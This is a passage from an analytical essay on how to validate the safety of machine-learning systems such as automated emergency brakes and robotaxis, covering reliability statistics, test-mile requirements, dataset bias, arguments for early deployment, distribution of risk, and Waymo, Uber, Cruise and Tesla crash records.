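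Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the rest of the system so that the software did not need to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A tester can show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible if a simulator can generate them. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about replacing part of an already safe system with a computer that would have to be ultra-reliable. They accepted that engineers would use computers that offered new protection, for example against pilot error, but wanted the risk analysis to account for how little reliability anyone could validate.

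Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after nearly two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, setting out choices close to those engineers now face with machine learning. An operator could deploy a system with limited confidence in its safety, or not deploy it. Regulators could also set a less strict requirement, at least early in the system's life. Littlewood and Strigini wanted regulators who did so to present it openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheaper computing had since made much longer simulated tests possible. As tests get longer, doubts about the simulator's accuracy matter more.

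Aviation's record since then offers some support for judging software by how it was developed. Airliners full of software that nobody had tested to 10⁻⁹ have become extremely safe. But that record accumulated after the aircraft entered service, so it could not have justified their release. The precedent is also weaker for machine learning, because many of the car industry's recommended methods do not apply to a component without a specification, as Salay and Czarnecki found. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) draws on the 1993 papers to argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical AI. It concludes that engineers must understand or control the AI's inner workings, or else make something other than the AI responsible for safety.

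### What happens when the model changes

The 15-year test assumes that the brake stays the same throughout. IEC 61508 includes guidance on using a program's past operation as evidence of its reliability. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that this guidance applies only if the software has not changed at all.

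Littlewood and Strigini defend the caution behind the rule even when the change repairs a known fault, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Only a long run of the repaired program can rule this out. Even if every repair works, reliability improves more and more slowly because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data they analysed, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

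Retraining a neural network is a bigger change than most repairs, because it can alter millions of parameters at once and nobody can identify which behaviour stayed the same. If the manufacturer retrains its brake every three months, its 10,000 cars collect 5 million hours with each version. If no dangerous activation occurs in those hours, the manufacturer can claim a rate of fewer than one per 1.7 million hours, which is 60 times weaker than the target.

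Evidence from the older version still has some value. Engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version and look for cases where it does worse. But if the new version brakes at a different moment, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen afterwards. Bayesian methods can also carry over part of the earlier record, but only if someone can justify a claim about how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity even for ordinary programs.

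### How many miles show that a car is safer than a driver

Showing that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers requires less evidence than showing that a system meets ASIL D. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Applying the formula above to that rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The total is 11 million hours of driving, compared with 300 million for the emergency brake.

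This is a minimum, since it assumes that no one dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a failure rate to within 20 per cent. For cars that are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they calculated the distance needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
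|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller safety improvements take more test driving to detect. If automated cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. The American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and it fell enough over the next two decades that a car matching the drivers of 1994 would have failed the comparison by the end of that period.

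Crashes and injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. But people do not report all of them, and a car that has fewer minor crashes could still have more fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone. Their calculation of how many miles a claim needs still holds, but their estimate of how many years the driving would take assumes a fleet of 100 cars. A large commercial service can cover the distance much faster.

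### Test images are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the conditions of use. A developer who tests on sunny roads learns little about snow, however many hours they test. Suppose a certain kind of fog makes up one in 10,000 hours of driving, and the brake activates dangerously once in every 1,000 hours of it. That alone produces one dangerous activation in 10 million hours, ten times the limit. A test of 300 million hours that represents real driving would include 30,000 hours of this fog and about 30 dangerous activations in it, while a test of the same length on a route without this fog would include neither.

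Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this problem undermines most testing of image-recognition models. They define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over all the images it could encounter in its task. A random sample of those images gives a good estimate, which improves as the sample grows, but developers rarely have one. They choose categories, then fill them with photographs from search engines or their own cameras. This makes some images more likely than others to enter the test set, and those may also be the ones the model is more likely to classify correctly.

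For a large population, the expected squared error of an accuracy measured on n images is approximately

ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

where σ² measures how much the model's correctness varies from image to image, and is at most 1/4. The important term is ρ, the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the model's getting it right. In the worst case, ρ² equals n/(N − n). The sample size then cancels out and the error stays at its maximum, no matter how many images the developer adds. Nor can anyone calculate ρ from the test set itself, because that requires knowing how the model performs on the images left out.

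Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that ρ is 0.1 and that the developer has tested half of all possible images. The result is only as accurate as one from a random sample of 100 images, with an expected error of up to 5 percentage points. They conclude that a developer who wants to be within 5 points must test at least half of all possible images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ if there are 10²⁰.

That conclusion is too strong. The paper's own bound rules out a ρ as large as 0.1 in a small sample. If a developer tests a billion images out of 10²⁰, ρ can be at most about three in a million. If ρ is a tenth of that maximum, the expected error is again no more than 5 points, but with a billion images instead of 5 × 10¹⁹. The mathematics shows that more images cannot make up for a bad way of choosing them, and that a developer needs independent reason to think the choice was good, but it does not show that every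 test set is worthless.

Evidence suggests that the bias is often serious. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They also cite classifiers that did much worse on new test images, even though researchers had collected these the same way as the originals. Lohn found that accuracy usually declines gradually as images become less like the training data. A good test result is therefore some evidence of how a system will perform in similar conditions, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for them.

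### Evidence from a fleet in service

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception when ordinary operation generates the data. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes for a year, and its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's future X-rays. It does not represent other hospitals unless someone can show that their X-rays are similar.

A fleet of cars in service fits this exception fairly well. If the operator counts every hour driven, nobody has picked out the easy hours. If the cars, software and streets stay the same, the main remaining assumption is that next year will be like this year. The objection to hand-picked test images is therefore much weaker here.

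A driving record is evidence mainly about the conditions in which it was collected. According to IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American insurers, Phoenix accounted for just over half of the driverless miles that the robotaxi company Waymo drove in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Such a record is good evidence about Phoenix but poor evidence about a city with snowy winters. Similarly, if a service stops in heavy rain, its record supports a safety claim only for dry weather and light rain. That is acceptable if the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in, has the same restriction, but not if the operator wants to claim more.

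Fleet data also include only the failures that someone notices. A crash leaves a record, but if the network misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, there may be no record of the failure. Outsiders need to know the mileage to calculate a crash rate, but the United States has no national requirement to report it for automated vehicles. IIHS notes that companies other than Waymo release little or no such data.

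The greatest drawback of service data is that they arrive only after the system has started to put people at risk. In the invented country from the previous section, cars drive 9 billion hours a year, so fitting the brake to every car would produce 300 million hours of evidence in 12 days. If the brake activated dangerously once in a million hours, it would do so about 25 times a day. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, the same brake would first activate dangerously after about 18 days on average, and the operator could then stop using it.

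Kalra and Paddock favour a gradual approach, with pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that set dates for reviewing the evidence and changing the safety requirements. If a brake's rate of dangerous activations is exactly at the limit of p per hour, it would be expected to cause three during the 3/p hours needed to test it, whatever the limit is. The faults of a much worse brake would appear sooner, but this limits the harm only if the operator detects them and withdraws the brake.

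## The argument for accepting more risk

If only service can supply the evidence that a system is safe, somebody has to let it into service before the evidence exists. Defenders of early deployment think regulators should do so, and they have more reasons than the shortage of test miles. Their argument has five steps:

1. Existing practice already kills people.
2. A learned system may do less harm than existing practice while still falling short of the safety, or the proof of safety, that engineers normally demand.
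3. Each year of waiting for the normal standard therefore costs lives.
4. Learned systems improve mainly through use, so waiting also delays the safer versions that would follow.
5. Regulators should therefore allow such systems into service before they meet the normal standard.

Most people who argue for accepting more risk have cars in mind. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) starts from the roughly 30,000 people who die in American crashes each year, mostly through human error, and concludes that waiting for perfect machines keeps far-from-perfect drivers at the wheel. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, adds that the harms of keeping a technology out are real but hard to see because, unlike crash victims, the people whom a delayed braking system would have saved can't be identified. Even *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which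 defends research on the ethics of automated driving, calls this perhaps the strongest argument against work that might slow automation down.

Because of its first premise, the argument applies mainly to activities that are dangerous today. Roads are dangerous, so a safer automated driver could save many people. Commercial jets are already so safe that a learned component could prevent few deaths, and delaying it until it meets the normal standard would cause few.

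### Early aviation and consent

Defenders of accepting more risk can point to the history of aviation, which was not always as safe as it is now. The National Academies committee credits the Wright brothers' willingness to accept more risk with making one of history's great engineering achievements possible. If society had held the first aeroplanes to modern airliner standards, it would never have developed airliners.

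But the committee describes a risk that the innovators accepted for themselves. The Wrights flew their own machine over sand dunes. A passenger in a robotaxi makes a somewhat similar choice, though with much less knowledge of the machine. A pedestrian crossing in front of it and a driver in the next lane make no such choice.

Defenders can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or exhausted drivers either. If an automated car lowers a pedestrian's risk, it is hard to see what the pedestrian loses by not being asked. This reply works only if the risk to bystanders falls. If the risk rises or is unknown, the Wright brothers are a poor precedent, and someone with authority to act for the public has to decide.

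### What Kalra and Groves calculated

The best-known attempt to quantify the argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares releasing automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

Their model estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves explain in its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the user has to supply the inputs, which the model does not predict. These include how fast people adopt the cars, how much extra travel the cars encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

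RAND researchers ran 500 scenarios for the release of autonomous vehicles. In the short term, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them. In the long term, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths, and in some scenarios to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

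| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10 per cent safer | About 90 per cent safer |
| Year the cars become about 90 per cent safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they account for 80 per cent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that yearly deaths without automation stay constant and that adoption and safety rise linearly between the dates in the table, with adoption in the early scenario continuing at the same pace until 2070. Under these assumptions, early release saves about twice as many lives as late release, close to RAND's result. Less than a tenth of the saving comes before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves more lives mainly because people replace their cars slowly, so starting earlier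 means that more of them already have the technology by the time it is very safe.

In this simplified calculation, the safety of the first cars has little effect on how many lives are saved by 2070. Suppose they start out 50 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and still become 90 per cent safer by 2035. With a baseline of 37,000 deaths a year, they cause roughly 1,700 extra deaths in the first five years, but by 2070 they have saved 98 per cent as many lives as cars that started out 10 per cent safer. The case for releasing slightly safer cars therefore also applies to cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, provided that they improve on schedule.

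If the cars do not improve, the result reverses. Cars that stayed 10 per cent safer than human drivers until 2070 would save less than a quarter as many lives as the nearly perfect cars released in 2040. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on later improvement, which is an input to the model.

Kalra and Groves were more cautious than their headline figures suggest. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. If only early release risks a backlash that ends automation for good, then on the figures in the table it still saves more lives on average unless that risk is above about 47 per cent. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes a similar passage from the report, which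 suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.

### The unknown failure rate

Showing that a learned system does less harm than existing practice requires knowing how often it fails. Kalra and her colleague Paddock had already shown that test driving before release cannot establish how often self-driving cars will cause deaths. The 2017 model nevertheless assumes perfect knowledge of how safe the cars are on the day of release, as Philip Koopman and Wagner point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims.

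Even a generous test programme, with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 billion miles of simulation based on the recordings, would miss many rare events. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each happening once in 100 million miles on average. The recordings would contain no example of about 18 of them, which together would occur about once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of these events killed somebody, they would cause a death every 54 million miles. American drivers were involved in about one death every 92 million miles in 2013, so a car could pass the whole programme without an incident and still be deadlier than the drivers it replaced.

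Koopman and Wagner also offer the best reply to this objection. They accept that a manufacturer cannot be highly confident in a car's safety on the first day and that only deployment can remove the uncertainty. Under what they call a positive trust balance, the manufacturer may deploy when it can reasonably expect the car to be safe enough. It must also test as much as is practicable, follow established engineering practice, maintain a strong safety culture and monitor the cars closely. It must investigate near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are usually more common and can reveal a fault before anyone dies. It may not set low initial goals because it expects later updates to fix the bugs.

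Their reply replaces the claim that a system does less harm with the weaker claim that it can be expected to do less harm. Suppose a company thinks its cars are equally likely to have half the death rate of human drivers or 1.4 times that rate. The expected death rate is 5 per cent lower than that of human drivers, yet there is an even chance that the cars are 40 per cent deadlier. Selling them to everyone would gamble with far more of other people's lives than running a few hundred under close watch. So small a fleet would have too few deaths to show whether the cars are deadlier than human drivers, but its crashes and near misses might.

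Improvement through use makes the monitoring harder because engineers improve a learned system by changing it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update may invalidate the experience gained before it. A company therefore can't easily have both a rapidly improving car and a long record with one version of it. Defenders can cite the good record of earlier versions, but that helps only a little, as Littlewood and Strigini found for ordinary software.

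The claim that systems improve mainly through use is also too strong. A car with frozen parameters does not learn as it drives. Engineers retrain its model on recordings, many of which they can make with a trained driver at the wheel. They can also run the software without letting it control the car and compare its choices with the driver's. RAND answers that test fleets are small and accumulate miles slowly. That is a good reason to expect wide deployment to speed up learning, but it does not show that learning requires deployment.

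The case for early release does not depend on this premise. In the simplified calculation, early release still saves about 1.8 times as many lives as late release if the early cars stay 10 per cent safer until 2040, when engineers who learned nothing from them produce much better software and install it in every car. This result holds only if the old sensors and computers can run the new software, so the model includes the ability to upgrade as an input.

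### Who bears the risk

The average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every American car becomes automated overnight and yearly road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked school crossings, killed by speeding cars that ran red lights. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that most people would reject some outcomes even if they saved 30,000 lives a year.

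In his other, less contrived example, robotaxis never kill their passengers but triple pedestrian deaths, from about 7,500 a year to about 22,600. Total deaths still fall well below 40,000, but people who cannot afford a robotaxi face much more danger when they walk.

Something milder may already have happened in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the city's fire department took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They add that the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which probably explains part of the cluster. Most of the incidents involved cars interfering with emergency crews, such as by stopping in their way, and none definitely injured anyone. A count of injuries would leave out nearly all of this risk, even though people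 can die when a fire engine arrives late.

Averages per mile also don't account for changes in how far people travel. If automated cars are 10 per cent safer per mile but people travel 12 per cent further, total deaths rise slightly. Koopman and Widen worry in particular about passengers who switch from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. A reader of Koopman's essay replied that a new trip also has value to the person who makes it, and that society accepts some deaths for the sake of mobility by not limiting motorway speeds to 40 miles per hour. This is a fair answer for new trips, but not for trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or train.

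Defenders can also say that human driving already distributes risk unfairly, and that nobody designed that distribution. Koopman wants regulators to set several separate limits, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and to reject a car that breaks any of them. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for perfection. But defenders can point out that in his robotaxi example, a regulator who enforced the limit on pedestrian risk would reject a change that saves about 17,000 lives a year. Koopman concedes that his approach might at first save somewhat fewer lives than a policy based only on the number of deaths.

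The choice is rarely as stark as in his examples. A company whose cars endanger pedestrians can slow them down near schools or keep them off certain streets, and a limit on pedestrian risk gives it a reason to do so. The objection shows that a lower total is not enough to justify releasing automated cars, but not that they should stay off the road.

### Shared faults and lasting limits

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars that run the same software share its faults. In one crash that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked only its front half and drove into the back. Any other car with the same software could have done the same. Shared infrastructure can also stop many cars at once. After a concert overloaded the mobile network, a group of robotaxis became stranded on a street unrelated to the event, and Koopman and Widen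 ask what would happen in an earthquake.

Shared faults matter even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Suppose an update to a national fleet has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that kills 100 people before anyone stops it. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as in an ordinary fatal crash. But a regulator that gives extra weight to accidents with many victims, as HSE does, would treat the update as the worse risk.

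Defenders have a strong reply, because corrections spread as widely as faults. After one robotaxi hits a bus, the operator can fix the software in every car within days, whereas other drivers learn almost nothing from a human driver's crash. Whether sharing software helps or harms therefore depends on how quickly the operator notices and fixes faults. The operator can also limit the damage from bad updates by sending each one to a few cars first.

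Another worry is that a limit, once loosened, stays loose. ALARP itself creates some pressure to keep it loose, because a manufacturer with a million cars on the road could ask for the allowance that HSE makes for old plants by arguing that new sensors would cost too much to fit. This concern applies mainly to hardware, since software is cheaper to replace.

American recalls are also badly suited to tightening a general limit. Koopman explains that a recall usually begins with a specific defect, such as an airbag that fails to inflate. A car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason normally stays on sale. He imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become more dangerous, but regulators would find no specific defect to justify a recall.

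Defenders can point out that societies do tighten safety rules. Air travel became far safer over the twentieth century, and Britain introduced licences for adventure sports, though only after the deaths at Lyme Bay. Kalra and Paddock's proposal to set review dates in advance better answers the worry that loose limits will stay in place, because a limit would then expire unless someone made the case for keeping it.

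### Competition between nations

Another argument for accepting more risk is that a country that deploys AI slowly will fall behind its rivals, and above all that the United States will fall behind China. The harm from delay would be a loss of power, which nobody can count in lives the way Kalra and Groves count road deaths.

The most detailed attack on this argument is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It examines general-purpose AI models in military use, including models that help select targets, and argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the idea of an arms race to replace established risk limits with weaker ones of their own.

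Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the quantitative study of risk. Starr argued that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. He thought a society became more autocratic when experts also made the decision. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, the figure HSE later used for risks to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

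Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI developers for presenting general tests of a model's abilities as safety evidence. In a conventional safety case, engineers argue that a system meets a limit somebody else has set, whereas Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. This difference is a good reason to look for unfamiliar failures, but it does not make comparing total deaths meaningless.

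They expect weak military limits to harm the country that adopts them, because commercial models give military systems new security holes that adversaries can exploit. They also expect the low standards to spread, since military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems such as policing and energy. But they give no case in which a weak military limit for AI has already lowered a civilian one.

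In a 2025 speech, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, and he named reliable power plants among the things to build. Khlaaf and Myers West, who criticise this view, reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* article by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. The article mainly proposes tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would protect an American lead without lowering any safety limit at home. A person can therefore want the US to win the AI race and still reject weaker safety standards.

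Defence has a legitimate claim to different risk limits, since a commander may reasonably use an imperfect system when the alternative is to lose soldiers. But military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the system helps. And if two rival countries both loosen their limits to get ahead, both take on more risk and neither may gain a lead.

The same reasoning has spread to nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Guerra and Khlaaf, also for AI Now, describes how AI companies' demand for electricity has added to pressure for faster reactor licensing. The companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

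Guerra and Khlaaf object to pressure on two long-standing radiation rules. The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The ALARA principle requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf say that critics of these rules have no well-tested replacement. They add that people near a reactor would bear extra risk for power that might go only to data centres, which removes the usual justification for exposing them.

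A White House order of 23 May 2025 makes the opposing case that the US nuclear regulator has guarded against remote risks without accounting for the economic and geopolitical harm of building so few reactors, and that the linear no-threshold model lacks a sound scientific basis. It directs the regulator to reconsider both rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Defenders of automated cars make the same point about overlooked harm, and it deserves the same weight here. But a regulator cannot determine which limit to use instead from doubts about the model at low doses alone.

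This dispute is mostly about accepting more risk from reactors for the sake of AI, and concerns risk from AI itself only where language models help write licence applications. According to *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the US Department of Energy and its partners used an AI system to produce 208 pages of application material in a day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that small errors in such documents could have catastrophic effects, and that engineers who do not write the safety argument will understand the plant less well. Their objection would apply much more strongly to a system that wrote the safety analysis than to this one, which converted an existing analysis into another format.

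### Which kinds of extra risk survive

The argument can support a system that fails more often than engineers would allow in a conventional component, but only if the system is expected to do less harm over its lifetime than existing practice. The learned brake in the invented country exceeds aviation's limit but saves lives, and none of the objections shows that having no automatic brake would be better. But defenders of the learned brake have to compare it with the best available alternative, and in that country the argument favours the older radar brake.

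Weaker evidence is much harder to defend when a system is deployed to everyone at once. The benefit depends on a failure rate that nobody knows, and a fault shared by every copy could affect the whole country before anyone notices it. An expected but unproven improvement can justify a small deployment, because a mistake then harms fewer people and the operator has time to withdraw the system.

A lower average risk does not justify shifting risk from one group to another without disclosing it. A government might still choose to permit the shift, but it would have to say who faces more danger and why no practicable design change would protect them. Competition between countries does not remove that duty or give a company the authority to decide for the public.

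The argument is strongest for temporary extra risk in trials. Koopman and Wagner, among the sharper critics of the 2017 model, allow it, and Kalra and Paddock recommend it. The consent objection still applies, since a pedestrian near a trial has not volunteered for it. A public authority can only partly answer that objection, by deciding openly how many people the trial may expose to the risk, for how long, and what result will end it early.

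## What automated vehicles on public roads have shown

Robotaxi companies put learned systems on public roads before anyone could prove the cars were safe. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven far enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Two other companies, Uber and Cruise, each had a serious accident with a pedestrian and later left the business.

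### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures imply that its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured somebody, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,024 estimated for human drivers. Its cars were in 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 estimated for human drivers.

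| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
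| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end group includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could do little to prevent.

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Under the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, a count of three gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. If the human figure is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is therefore between about 85 and 99 per cent. For all injury crashes the range is narrower, about 79 to 85 per cent.

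The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. The 2026 figures apply the same method to nearly five times the distance.

### Building the human benchmark

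The benchmark for human drivers uses police-reported crashes and miles travelled by passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. This matters because the resulting human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Federal rules require Waymo to report all of its injury crashes, whereas people do not report every crash. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the human figure is raised to include them. Without this correction, the human figure would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction.

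The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The weakest point is how Waymo classifies serious injuries. Waymo relies on police reports and marks a case as unknown until the report arrives. Only three cases have been confirmed, so if late reports confirmed three more, the improvement would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

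Nobody can yet usefully compare the fatal crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely differ from the average. For this reason, Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It has instead reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations start from human mistakes, so they can't reveal fatal crashes that only the software would cause.

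### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and an operator that stayed on easy streets would look safer than it was. Weighting the benchmark by district corrects most of this bias. The weighting does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it.

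The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

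Some critics distrust a comparison that Waymo runs itself. The company publishes the crash reports and mileage behind its figures, so others can repeat the calculation. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, made its own assessment in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles, judged which of them a human driver would probably have had to report to the police, and concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage data.

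Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that a Senate hearing drew attention when it emerged that some people supporting robotaxis work outside the United States. The crash comparison measures the whole service, including its staff, so remote help does not weaken it. But because the low crash rate results from a combination of learned software, several kinds of sensor, maps, operating limits and people, it does not show how often the neural networks are wrong.

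Waymo crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Waymo's injury figures might be lower partly because robotaxis travelling between passengers have nobody inside to injure, but airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

The comparison pools every version of the software since the service began. Waymo defends this on the grounds that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool different manufacturers' products. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the technology has reduced harm so far, but the pooled result is weak evidence about the next update.

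Cheap robotaxis might also lead people to travel more. Waymo says that total travel would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. That figure is too low for trips that replace human driving, because Waymo's cars, at 18 per cent of the human crash rate, could drive more than five times the distance they replaced before causing more injury crashes than human drivers would have. This calculation does not cover trips that replace a bus ride or would not otherwise have happened.

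### Failures of perception, fallback, supervision and disclosure

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off when its own software was driving, and relied on the person at the wheel to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests.

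In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe fallback, but here it made her injuries worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators.

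Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes an NHTSA investigation of nine crashes in fog, glare and other poor conditions. The cameras had failed to detect hazards, and the software had not alerted drivers quickly enough. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

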